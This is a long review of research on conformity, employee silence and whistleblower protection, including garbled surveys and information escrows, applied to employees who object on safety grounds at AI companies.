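An objector usually wants to change the decision as well as hold out against it. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and his colleagues reversed Asch's design to see whether a minority could influence a majority. They put two actors in each group with four female participants and showed the group 36 blue slides. When both actors called every slide green, participants said "green" 8.4 percent of the time, and about a third of them said it at least once. When the actors called only two thirds of the slides green, participants said it 1.25 percent of the time. In groups without actors, participants almost never said it.

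The consistent pair had much less influence than Asch's majorities, but far more than the inconsistent pair. This supports the idea that objectors lose influence when they waver. But the actors had no evidence to respond to, so the result does not mean that objectors should refuse to revise their views. An employee who changes a risk estimate after a new test, and explains why, may seem more credible.

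In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues tested how large a minority must be to overturn a group's established practice. They divided 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, members met in pairs and tried to agree on a name for a pictured face, earning money if they chose the same name and losing money if they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added a minority, about 15 to 35 percent of the group, who always used a different one. Minorities below about 25 percent failed to change the convention, while larger ones won over most or all of the other members, and in one case a single additional person made the difference.

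The experiment is direct evidence that a small change in the size of a minority can have a large effect, as Kuran and Granovetter predicted. The 25 percent figure probably does not apply to safety disputes, because nobody in the experiment had a reason to prefer one name over another, and everyone earned more by matching whichever name the group used. A manager who wants to release a product has a preference, and also has authority that no participant had. A quarter of the staff might be far too few to stop that manager, while one board member with a deciding vote might be enough.

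### Did Asch mainly show independence?

Some psychologists think the usual account of Asch's experiments gets their lesson backward. Friend, Rafferty and Bramel argued this in 1990 after reviewing how social psychology textbooks described the experiments. They pointed out that most answers were correct, and that Asch cared as much about how people resist a group as about why they yield. According to the British Psychological Society, Richard Griggs later reviewed 20 recent textbooks and found that 16 mentioned that about 75 percent of participants yielded at least once, but none mentioned that 95 percent defied the majority at least once.

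In 2006, Bert Hodges and Anne Geyer offered a different explanation for why participants yielded. They argued that participants had to balance telling the truth against respecting the others in the room, who also seemed to be reporting honestly. By agreeing on some trials and disagreeing on others, participants could show that they saw things differently without dismissing everyone else. Jetten and Hornsey note in *The line between conformity and resistance* (2014) that Western cultures tend to treat going along with a majority as weakness, which may make this more charitable explanation easy to miss.

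Both arguments have good replies. People who judged the lines alone were almost never wrong, so an error rate above a third is a large effect even if most answers were correct. Tact may explain why someone agreed three times out of 12, but it explains less convincingly why 35 students agreed at least eight times. The lower error rate for written answers does not show whether people agreed out of tact or for approval, because they have less need for either when nobody can hear them.

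Which figure applies to a safety objector depends on how the company makes decisions. If a release needs one signature on one day, a person who would resist on most occasions may still give way that day. If the question comes up every week, the same person will have many chances to object, and even an occasional objection may force a closer look. Asch's participants gave the correct answer nearly two thirds of the time against a unanimous majority, so his results do not support the claim that dissent usually collapses.

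### From the laboratory to the workplace

Colleagues know one another and have to keep working together, whereas most participants in these experiments could walk away. It is unclear whether this makes colleagues more likely to yield. At one of the three colleges in Asch's main experiment, participants often faced acquaintances and sometimes friends. They seemed to find the conflict more painful than other students did, but made errors 33.4 percent of the time, compared with 43.0 and 39.3 percent at the other two colleges. The differences could be due to chance, and the college also taught its students to value independence. In Japan, one experiment that Bond and Smith reviewed found much more conformity among friends than among strangers, while another found no difference. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a 2019 experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which students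 conformed more to members of their own group than to outsiders.

Asch also prevented his participants from discussing the lines, whereas people at work give reasons, which can change minds. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, asked 58 people about a local political issue before and after exposing them to opposing views. According to Franzen and Mader, 38 percent changed their opinion after a face-to-face discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, compared with 8 percent of those who only read information that contradicted their opinion. The sample was small, and the discussion combined arguments with social pressure, so the gap may not be due to pressure alone. Still, it suggests that an employee in a long meeting may face a stronger influence than a participant who only hears other people's answers, as in Asch's experiments.

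None of the experiments described here threatened anyone's job, so we can't infer from their error rates what share of safety objections would collapse at an AI company. That share could be higher or lower. Comparisons within an experiment are more useful because the researcher changed one condition and kept the rest the same. The benefit of having an ally is the finding most likely to apply at a company, since it appeared both when people judged lines among their peers and, in Milgram's experiment, when they defied an authority over something they believed was hurting another person. But an employer can dismiss an ally, which the majority in Asch's experiments had no power to do.

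## Experiments on reporting, protection and anonymity

### Obeying, refusing or reporting

Asch's participants could agree with the group or contradict it, but they had nobody to report it to. In 2012, the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange published a variation on Milgram's experiments that added this option. At a university in Amsterdam, an experimenter told each student about an earlier study of sensory deprivation. Its participants had panicked and hallucinated, and the researchers had ignored two people who asked to stop. He said he wanted to repeat it with students, and asked each one to write an enthusiastic message persuading friends to take part, without mentioning the harm. He then left the student alone with a computer, a mailbox and forms for complaining anonymously to a research ethics committee.

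Of the 149 students, 77 percent wrote the message and reported nothing, 14 percent refused to write it and 9 percent reported the study. The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. Only 4 percent expected to obey, while 32 percent expected to refuse and nearly two thirds expected to report it. If most employees say in a company survey that they would speak up, that is therefore weak evidence that they would.

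Nine of the 14 students who reported the study had also written the message. They did what the experimenter asked and objected where he could not see them, so an anonymous channel can bring out objections from people who comply in public. But 135 students did not use the channel. Some may not have realized that they could do more than refuse. The experimenter noticed that students who refused often lost interest in their surroundings. Refusing did not stop him from asking the next student.

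*Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023), a review of research methods, distinguishes staged situations like this one from hypothetical scenarios, recollections of real cases and economic games. Most of the experiments on protection are economic games, in which participants earn money that depends on their own and other people's choices. These games allow researchers to count even the misconduct that nobody reports. However, the misconduct in them is a clear breach of a rule, unlike many of the hazards that safety objectors report.

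### How others treat people who report

Even people who behave honestly may not want a colleague who reports others. In *Nobody likes a rat* (Reuben and Stephenson, 2013), participants could report members of their group who lied for personal gain. When the groups were fixed, enough people reported lies to make lying unprofitable. When groups could choose their members, they generally shunned those who had reported someone, even if nobody in the group was lying. This allowed groups to form in which lying was common.

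A law against dismissal would not prevent this kind of rejection, because an AI company can keep an objector on the payroll while every team leader declines to work with them.

Public opinion can also affect the decision to report. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, set up small firms with a manager and two employees, while six other participants played the public. The manager could break the law to increase the firm's earnings, which benefited the employees but cost the public money. An employee who reported the manager paid $2.50, and the manager paid a $7 fine. In some sessions the employee also received a $5 reward, and in some the public could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face. The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the lawbreaking cost it money.

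When the public did not know about the harm, the reward raised the share of employees willing to report from 19 to 59 percent among those who did not expect to be judged, and from 9 to 40 percent among those who did. Expecting to be judged lowered willingness to report by about 15 percentage points on average. When the public knew about the harm, the reward raised the share from 18 to 57 percent among employees who expected to be judged, but the share stayed near 20 percent among those who did not. Each of the eight conditions had only about 26 employees, so the individual percentages are rough.

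The public can rarely see the harm that an AI safety researcher fears, because it has not happened yet. The results suggest that keeping an objector's name from the public would help in such cases. They give less support for relying on public sympathy to make up for a lack of other protection.

Rewards can also backfire. Fiorin, in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. Offering money made them less willing to report absences when they believed the absent colleagues might be punished. Fiorin attributed this to a moral aversion to being paid for harming others. Safety objectors may feel the same aversion to a reward if their report could get a friend fired.

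### Protection from dismissal

The clearest test of legal protection is *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020), in which groups of four played 30 rounds. In each round, an employer could earn money by breaking a rule, which harmed another participant. An employee could report the employer to a participant acting as prosecutor, who decided whether to investigate. The employer could then dismiss the employee and hire a replacement. Half of the employees were more productive than the replacement and half were less.

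In the sessions without protection, employers dismissed 30 percent of the more productive employees who had filed a report, compared with 1 percent of those who had not, even though dismissing them cost the employers money. In the sessions with protection, employers could not dismiss anyone who had filed a report, true or false.

| Outcome | No protection | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
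| More productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported when there was none | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees who reported when there was none | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection made employees more willing to report real misconduct. But prosecutors investigated a smaller share of reports, and more misconduct went undetected. Employers broke the rule at least as often as before.

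The prosecutors had good reason to be selective. A prosecutor lost 20 points for investigating and finding nothing. If there was misconduct, the prosecutor lost 10 points for investigating and 20 for ignoring it. Investigating was therefore worthwhile only if at least two thirds of reports were true. The share of true reports was 71 percent without protection but only 58 percent with it.

False reports do not fully explain why prosecutors left some reports uninvestigated. In another version of the experiment, employees received protection only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. The share who reported falsely fell to 19 percent among less productive employees and 5 percent among more productive ones, and 76 percent of all reports were true. Prosecutors would have done best to investigate every report, but they investigated only 79 percent. They seem to have distrusted protected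 employees more than the evidence warranted.

False reporting depended on what employees stood to gain. The less productive employees expected to lose their jobs whatever they did, so a false report could only help them. In a version where employers had no financial reason to replace them, false reports without protection almost disappeared. Protection still roughly doubled the reporting of real misconduct, to more than 90 percent, and misconduct by employers of less productive staff fell from 50 to 32 percent. But with protection, about half or more of the employees were again willing to make false reports. False reports carried no penalty in any of these games. Real employees would risk their reputations, so they would probably make fewer.

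A rule that protects only objectors who turn out to be right would work badly in safety disputes. Someone who correctly warns of a 10 percent chance of an accident would lose protection nine times out of ten, because no accident would happen.

Wallmeier (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, separated anonymity from immunity, which prevented the manager from taking money from an employee who reported. A manager chose whether to embezzle money from a third participant, and the employee chose whether to report it. The manager then chose whether to cooperate with the employee by sending money. The amount sent was tripled, and the employee could return part of it. With anonymity, the manager decided whether to cooperate before learning whether the employee had reported anything.

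| Outcome | Neither | Anonymity | Immunity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees willing to report embezzlement | 72% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Employees willing to report falsely | 13% | 22% | 31% | 54% |
| Managers who embezzled | 41% | 32% | 24% | 8% |
| Managers who cooperated | 30% | 34% | 26% | 17% |

The differences between anonymity alone and no protection were small enough to be due to chance. Immunity had clearer effects, but every participant played eight rounds without it before playing eight with it, so experience may explain part of the change. Combining anonymity with immunity nearly eliminated embezzlement, but it also led more than half of the employees to say they would report an innocent manager.

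Cooperation was also lowest when employees had both protections. Managers who embezzled and were not reported were more likely to cooperate afterward, apparently because they took the employee's silence as a sign of loyalty. If managers at an AI company read silence the same way, employees who keep quiet about a hazard may gain their trust, which would put objectors at a disadvantage even if nobody retaliates against them.

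Protection also does little if reports change nothing. In another experiment, participants were willing to report misconduct when punishment for it was severe and certain, and misconduct then fell substantially (*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, 2023). For a safety objection, the equivalent of such punishment is a real chance that managers will delay or change the release.

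### How garbling works

The managers in Wallmeier's experiment eventually learned who had reported them. With garbling, even someone who obtains the full record cannot tell who complained.

Suppose a company asks a team of 100 people whether a model is too dangerous to release, and 10 of them would truthfully say yes. A computer keeps every "yes" but changes a random 20 percent of the "no" answers to "yes."

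1. Ten people say yes, and the computer records all ten answers correctly.
2. Ninety people say no, and the computer switches about 18 of their answers to yes.
3. The record now has 28 yes answers, or 28 percent of the team.
4. The company knows the switching rate, so it can recover the true share: (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 10 percent.

Only ten of the 28 recorded yes answers (about 36 percent) are real, so a manager who saw a yes beside an employee's name would be wrong to assume that the employee had objected.

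If R is the recorded share of yes answers and π is the switching rate, the true share is (R − π) / (1 − π). This works on average, but in any one survey the computer may switch a few more or fewer answers than expected. The typical error, in either direction, is about 1.5 percentage points among 1,000 employees and 4.7 points in a team of 100. In a team of ten it is 15 points, which makes the estimate almost useless.

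A company can reduce the error by deciding in advance how many answers it will automatically record as yes. If it randomly selects 20 of the 100 employees before the survey and records a yes for each of them whatever they say, the typical error falls from 4.7 points to about 1.5. In a team of ten, it falls from 15 points to five. But this gives employees less protection, because a manager who knows that the computer selected exactly two people in a team of ten can tell from a third yes that somebody objected.

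### Who should control the noise

In an older method, randomized response, respondents give the false answers themselves. An employee might roll a die in private, say yes on a one or two, and answer truthfully on any other number. A yes therefore does not prove that the employee's true answer is yes.

But employees with nothing to report may be afraid to say yes when the die roll requires it. If they say no instead, most of the remaining yes answers come from people who do have something to report. A yes then becomes more incriminating, so even fewer people are willing to give one. In theory, randomized response ends up no better than asking directly (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024, *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*). Hard garbling, in which the computer switches the answers, avoids this problem because a frightened respondent cannot opt out of it.

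Their laboratory experiments confirmed that hard garbling outperforms direct questions. In an earlier version, Chassang and Zehnder (2019) found that participants did not at first behave exactly as the theory predicted, but came to do so when they could learn from other people's results. They concluded that organizations could not rely on randomized response for regular use, but that hard garbling should keep working. With hard garbling, respondents have to trust whoever runs the computer, so in a one-time survey by an unfamiliar organization, some might prefer a die they can roll themselves.

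A short formula shows why garbling encourages people to report. In the model that Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, used, someone with a real complaint says yes if

*B* + (1 − π)(*S* − *p* × *K*) ≥ 0.

*B* is the personal satisfaction of speaking up, *S* is the value of what the organization might do in response, *p* is the chance that the answer leaks, and *K* is the harm the person expects if it does. The organization can leak the answer just by acting on the complaint, since the manager may then realize that someone complained.

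Suppose *B* is 1, *S* is 2 and *p* is one half, and that *K* is 8 when a recorded yes is certain to be real. Without garbling, the total is 1 + (2 − 4) = −1, so the employee stays silent. With the garbling in the earlier example, only 36 percent of recorded yes answers are real. If the expected harm falls in proportion, *K* drops to about 2.9 and the total rises to about 1.5, so the employee says yes. Garbling also makes silence less safe, because the computer may record a yes anyway, and this gives people another reason to answer truthfully.

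### The garment factories

Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling with workers at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers from an independent research institute telephoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually in the past year. The interviewers asked some workers directly. They told others that the system would record every yes as yes but change some no answers to yes, so that at least one in five recorded answers would be yes. The researchers discarded 101 interviews by one interviewer who had not followed the procedure.

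| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points (45%) |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points (290%) |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points (271%) |

The increases are in truthful yes answers, after the researchers corrected for the switched ones. Garbling had the largest proportional effect on the two more serious kinds of harassment. Across the garbled surveys, an estimated 13.5 percent of workers reported threats, 5.7 percent physical harassment and 7.7 percent sexual harassment. Based on what workers said when asked directly, complaints through the factories' own channels would have revealed rates of only about 3.7, 1.0 and 1.9 percent. A company that counts formal complaints may therefore miss most of the harassment.

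The researchers also tried simpler ways to reassure workers. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies first, and some did not ask for the worker's team or supervisor. Neither measure had a clear effect. Not asking for this information may have increased reports of physical harassment, but the evidence was weak.

The workers may not have been responding to the garbling itself. The interviewers also told them that the system made it "safe to report an issue," an assurance they did not give to workers they asked directly. Some may have trusted this assurance without following the explanation of how answers were switched. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, a follow-up trial in several factories, compares higher and lower switching rates, which should help separate the two explanations.

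The result is still some of the best evidence that anonymity can reveal concerns employees hide, because it comes from a real workplace where people feared their supervisors. It applies less directly to safety dissent, because workers know whether a supervisor hit them, while an employee who thinks a model is dangerous may be mistaken. A garbled survey can show that 100 of 1,000 employees think a model is dangerous, but not the test result that convinced them, so the company would also need another way to collect the evidence.

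### Information escrows

Information escrows, which Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed in 2012, can put objectors in touch with each other, which garbling cannot do because it hides who objected. A trusted intermediary holds each report until a set condition is met, such as a second report about the same problem.

An escrow keeps objectors anonymous until enough of them are willing to object together, so nobody has to go first. Suppose seven employees each tell an escrow how many names, including their own, an objection must have before theirs can be sent. Their answers are 3, 3, 4, 4, 8, 10 and 10. An open letter would never get its first signature, because none of them would sign alone. The escrow can send an objection from four of them, since four people will accept a group of that size. But gaps between thresholds can still block an objection. If one of the two who answered 4 had answered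 5, the escrow could send nothing.

Escrows also fail when only one person in a team has a complaint. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that when at least one worker in a team reported threats, the chance that a second worker did too was only 17 percent. The chance was 14 percent for physical harassment and 8 percent for sexual harassment. They concluded that a rule requiring several victims to come forward would miss most cases.

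However, these figures come from surveys of about seven workers per team, and the teams averaged about 53. If the estimated rates held across whole teams, an average team would have had about seven victims of threats and four of sexual harassment, though not always targeted by the same supervisor. An escrow open to everyone might therefore have produced many more matches than estimated, if victims were willing to use it.

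In an AI company, the number of people who could file matching reports depends on the hazard. Dozens may know that managers shortened a testing schedule, but perhaps only two understand a flaw in one monitoring system. If the escrow requires three matching reports, their warning will stay sealed while the release goes ahead. To avoid this, the escrow could prompt depositors, as the release date approaches, to choose whether to send their reports before the threshold is met.

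An escrow also needs protection from false deposits. If two reports are enough to trigger a match, a manager who suspects someone has objected could file a similar report to make the escrow reveal the other report. Requiring more reports makes this harder but also makes a genuine match less likely. The intermediary could instead put matched objectors in touch under pseudonyms and let them decide together whether to reveal their names.

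### Specialists and small teams

Anonymity works poorly when few people could have written the report. Mechtenberg and colleagues noted the argument that a formal right to anonymity may offer little protection, because often only a handful of people know about the misconduct. If four engineers saw a test result, a manager who reads an anonymous report about it has only four suspects. If only one of them has spent months arguing that the test matters, the manager may be able to guess who wrote the report without investigating.

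Garbling does not solve this problem, because a manager can combine the recorded answer with what they already believe. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the team's known critic will object to a release, and a 2 percent chance that an ordinary colleague will. The survey changes 20 percent of "no" answers to "yes". A recorded "yes" from the colleague then has only about a 9 percent chance of being real, compared with 88 percent for the critic. The method therefore gives much less protection to the specialist most likely to have noticed the hazard than to people whom nobody suspects.

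Removing technical details can make a report harder to trace, but may also make it less convincing. A warning that "testing was inadequate" could come from anyone, and managers can easily dismiss it. They would find it much harder to dismiss a warning that includes the test name, date and failure rate, but those details may identify its author. An outside reviewer could help by examining the evidence and confirming the flaw without repeating the objector's words, though the company would have to give the reviewer access.

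### Whether people believe anonymous reports

James Hunton and Jacob Rose reported in 2011 that members of corporate audit committees found anonymous allegations less credible than signed ones and would spend less on investigating them. The study is not reliable evidence, because Bentley University, where Hunton had taught, concluded in 2014 that he had committed research misconduct in two other studies, and journals have retracted more than 30 of his papers.

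Anonymity is still likely to make an objector somewhat less credible, because managers cannot easily find out whether an unknown person has a grudge, and because it may make false reports more common. If managers embezzled in a fifth of cases, the rates of true and false reporting in Wallmeier's game would make 58 percent of reports true with no protection, 49 percent with anonymity, and 29 percent with both anonymity and immunity. The drop from 58 to 49 percent is uncertain because the effects of anonymity alone could have been due to chance. Students in a game also risk less by lying than employees do.

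More objectors can make up for this loss of credibility. With the same figures, a second independent anonymous report would raise the probability that the misconduct is real from 49 to 78 percent, and a third would raise it to 93 percent. The reports have to be independent because colleagues who have persuaded one another may all be repeating one person's mistake. An escrow that hides each report until it finds a match makes copying harder, but colleagues may still have influenced one another before filing.

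## Surveys and interviews with employees and whistleblowers

### Why employees keep quiet

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports interviews with 40 employees who, unlike the students in most of the experiments, could offend a boss or damage their careers by speaking up. All worked full time, in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals, while studying part time for a business degree. Thirty-four of them (85 percent) had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with someone above them.

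The 34 include anyone who kept quiet at least once, even if they spoke up twenty other times, and about half of the 40 said they were generally comfortable raising problems. Most of the silences also came before any objection, so they don't show objections collapsing under pressure. One man who worked in information systems did object to some policies. He was told that he was becoming a troublemaker and should shut up, and he dropped the matter because he could not afford to risk his job.

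Twelve people said they feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer," eleven feared damaging a relationship, ten thought speaking up would change nothing, nine feared losing a job or a promotion, and eight did not want to hurt someone else. Many gave more than one reason. The order means little because each count is only one higher than the next.

Milliken and colleagues suggested how being labeled a "troublemaker" could harm an employee as much as formal punishment. Coworkers trust the person less, leave them out of discussions and stop cooperating with them. The person's work then suffers, and eventually their career does too. No manager has to decide to punish anyone, so the objector would struggle to prove retaliation.

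Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. This fits Chwe's account of common knowledge better than the idea that each employee thinks they are the only doubter. People can know that others agree with them and still not know whether anyone else would act. An anonymous poll might help them more by letting everyone see the same totals at once than by revealing their colleagues' views.

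The interviewers recruited volunteers in class, with a raffle for a restaurant gift certificate. Milliken and colleagues thought business students would understate their silence because they like to appear assertive. But people with a grievance may have been more willing to join a study about speaking to superiors, which would make the figure too high.

### Unspoken rules

Some employees keep quiet without having been threatened or ignored. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used four studies to examine beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. In interviews at a large corporation, these beliefs made employees reluctant to offer even suggestions that would help the company. A blog summary, From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five of them:

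- The boss identifies with the way things are done now and will take criticism personally.
- An employee needs solid data or a solution before speaking.
- An employee should not go over the boss's head.
- An employee should not embarrass the boss.
- Speaking up damages a career.

Anonymity might ease the fear of career damage, but it doesn't help an employee who thinks a concern isn't worth raising without solid data. That belief is especially restrictive in AI safety, where objectors often have only estimates. Using a hotline also means going over the boss's head. Detert and Edmondson wrote that reluctance to speak up sometimes feels less like intense fear than "a sense of inappropriateness" (quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*).

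According to *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012), employees absorb beliefs about when speaking up is risky from their dealings with authority over time. A researcher may therefore bring these beliefs from an earlier job to a company whose managers want to hear objections.

### What people say they would do

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to whether people intended to report than to whether they did. A survey that asks employees what they would do may therefore make their behavior look more predictable than it is.

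Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, asked about both intended and actual whistleblowing in one survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. This avoided comparing samples from studies with different designs, in which some factors had been measured only for intentions or only for actions. Nearly one in five employees had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their current company. Oelrich asked them whether they had reported it, and the others whether they would report such a case. The average score implies that about 43 percent of those who had suspected a case reported it.

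Fear appeared to matter more in real decisions than in hypothetical ones. On a five-point scale, each additional point of fear went with a drop of 0.32 points in actual reporting and 0.08 points in intended reporting. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because Oelrich recorded every real decision as a 1 or a 5, while hypothetical answers could fall in between. When Oelrich used only the firmest hypothetical answers, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. People who had kept quiet may also have exaggerated their fear afterward to justify their silence.

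Employees were more likely to report a real case if their company had more compliance measures, such as a compliance officer, a code of conduct, training and likely penalties for bribery. These measures had no clear effect on fear, so they may work by telling employees what counts as misconduct or by persuading them that the company will act on a report. Seniority and length of service made no clear difference, so a senior objector may not feel much safer than a junior one.

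### Drug-company whistleblowers

In *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) identified 42 whistleblowers in 17 fraud cases that drug companies settled between 2001 and 2009, and interviewed 26 of them. All had persisted with their objections and sued on the US government's behalf under a law that gives the whistleblower a share of any money recovered.

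Of the 22 who had worked for the company they accused, 18 first tried to fix the problem inside it. One took the complaint from a department head up to the chief executive. Twelve of the 22 said that superiors dismissed their complaints and told them to do as instructed. But these interviews cannot show how often internal complaints fail, because an employee whose company fixed the problem would have had little reason to sue.

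Eighteen of the 22 also described pressure from the company. Seven reported treatment such as worse sales territories or colleagues who stopped speaking to them, and four reported inducements such as a promotion or money. Five described threats, five lost their jobs and five said the company had blocked them from jobs elsewhere. Some companies changed employees' duties to make their sales targets impossible to meet, which gave the company an excuse to dismiss them. The law already banned retaliation, but it is difficult to show that a new sales territory is a punishment.

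Courts kept the lawsuits secret at first, but some whistleblowers had already complained internally and were obvious suspects. The suits took an average of 4.9 years. Afterward, only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the drug industry. Thirteen of the 26 whistleblowers reported health problems related to stress. The whistleblowers' median payment was $3 million after taxes and legal fees, and most thought it small for the time and damage. Even so, 22 of the 26 felt they had done something important.

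All 26 said that money had not motivated them to sue. People have an obvious reason to say this, as Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledged. The fact that only six had set out to bring this kind of lawsuit is more persuasive. The others came to it after consulting a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or because family or friends encouraged them.

Drug and Device Law Blog's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010) attacked the sample as biased because it included no prosecutors, manufacturers or unsuccessful whistleblowers. Unsuccessful whistleblowers are the most serious omission. They received no payment, so the interviews may understate how much whistleblowing usually harms the people who do it. Some unsuccessful whistleblowers may also have been wrong about the fraud.

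### Thirty well-known cases

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, March 2026) covers a wider range of industries. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Six involved safety violations.

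Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours on most cases, using interviews, news reports and academic work to record 58 details of each. They left a question open when the sources did not settle it, and gave a range. For example, between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, depending on how many of the unclear cases involved it.

| Outcome | Share of the 30 cases |
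|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

These were mostly established people. Their average age was 45, at least half had a postgraduate degree and at least a third were executives. At least 87 percent seemed to have a moral motive, though at least a third also had a grudge. Beri and Baker tried to correct for flattering accounts by comparing several people's versions of events.

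Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organization and half went outside. At least 83 percent made their final report to an outsider, so at least ten of the 15 who started inside later went outside. Kesselheim's interviews show the same shift. A journalist writing in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* also found from experience that whistleblowers usually approach the media only after raising a concern internally more than once. But all three sources would miss people whose company fixed the problem.

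Only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13 percent) sought anonymity. All four obtained it, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who had both leaked government documents, later lost it. Beri and Baker did not think the low figure applied to whistleblowers in general, because an anonymous source is less likely to become well known. They also suggested that distress had affected some people's judgment, and that going public can deter retaliation by making it easier to see. The 13 percent is therefore very weak evidence of how many AI employees would use an anonymous channel.

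The 57 percent retaliation rate is probably also higher than the rate among all employees who report a problem, because these cases are famous ones. With only 30 cases, chance could also move a rate near 50 percent by about 18 percentage points in either direction.

Beri and Baker acknowledged that the sample was small, favored famous cases, and contained only successful reports. To make up for the lack of failed reports, they recorded earlier unsuccessful attempts and looked for colleagues who knew about the wrongdoing but kept quiet. They found too little information about these colleagues to publish.

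### What AI staff say

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, has interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies. Many did not know about, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system, according to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination."

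The second employee's fear resembles what the business students told Milliken and colleagues about being labeled, and what drug-company staff said had happened to them. But it is one person's expectation. AIWI did not say how many people it interviewed or how it found them, and it published the quotations as part of a campaign to make companies disclose their whistleblowing policies.

AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use. The main part takes five minutes, and every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI tries to exclude outsiders through its recruitment methods, questions that only industry staff should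 be able to answer, and checks for contradictory answers.

AIWI has promised a report, but the survey's website gives no results, sample size or response rate. Even a large number of responses would not show how common silence is among AI staff, because employees choose whether to take part. People with a concern have more reason to answer, while the most frightened may not risk it. AIWI also promises on the website not to collect metadata, but then says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which might worry a careful reader.

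Companies can make this research harder. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. An employee there who heard about the letter might well hesitate to fill in AIWI's survey.

### Fear or futility

Employees could stay silent mainly out of fear or mainly because they think speaking up is futile. Beri and Baker looked for evidence of both. The table counts the cases in which each deterrent was present, and the last column excludes unclear cases.

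| Deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear | Share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 | 72% |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 | 71% |
| Loss of social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 | 67% |
| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 | 29% |
| Harm to the organization | 2 | 25 | 3 | 7% |

With the unclear cases included, social deterrents were present in 47 to 77 percent of all 30 cases, while fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act were each present in at least 40 percent. The first three deterrents are too close to rank. Everyone in the sample eventually spoke up, so the table shows which obstacles people overcame. A different obstacle may have stopped those who stayed silent.

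Milliken's interviews included employees who had stayed silent, and they also mentioned futility about as often as punishment. They mentioned being labeled negatively and damaging relationships slightly more often than either. Fear is therefore a more common explanation than futility only if it includes the fear of losing colleagues' goodwill, as well as the fear of losing a job or promotion. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies, one of them an experiment, which found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence. That finding could support either explanation, because a powerless employee may be both easy to punish and easy to ignore.

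Employees who expect a company to punish them apparently also tend to expect it to ignore the problem. Oelrich measured fear of retaliation with three questions, about harm at work, confidentiality and whether the company would investigate properly. The last question is about futility, but answers to all three were similar enough to form a single reliable scale.

The experiment with garment workers in Bangladesh is better evidence that fear has an effect of its own, because many more workers reported harassment when garbling protected their answers. It did not test what would happen if the factories also became more likely to act.

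Asking employees for their main reason for staying silent may not show whether fear of retaliation or doubt that objecting would work is responsible, because the decision can depend on both. Suppose an employee values stopping a release at $1 million and expects objecting to cost them $20,000 on average. If they think an objection has a 5 percent chance of success, it is worth $50,000 to them and they speak. After watching managers ignore several colleagues, they lower the chance to 1 percent, which makes the objection worth only $10,000, so they keep quiet. They could truthfully tell an interviewer that they were afraid of the consequences, although the danger to their job has not changed. Protection that cut the expected cost to $5,000 would persuade them to speak again, but no amount of protection would if they thought the objection had no chance of success.

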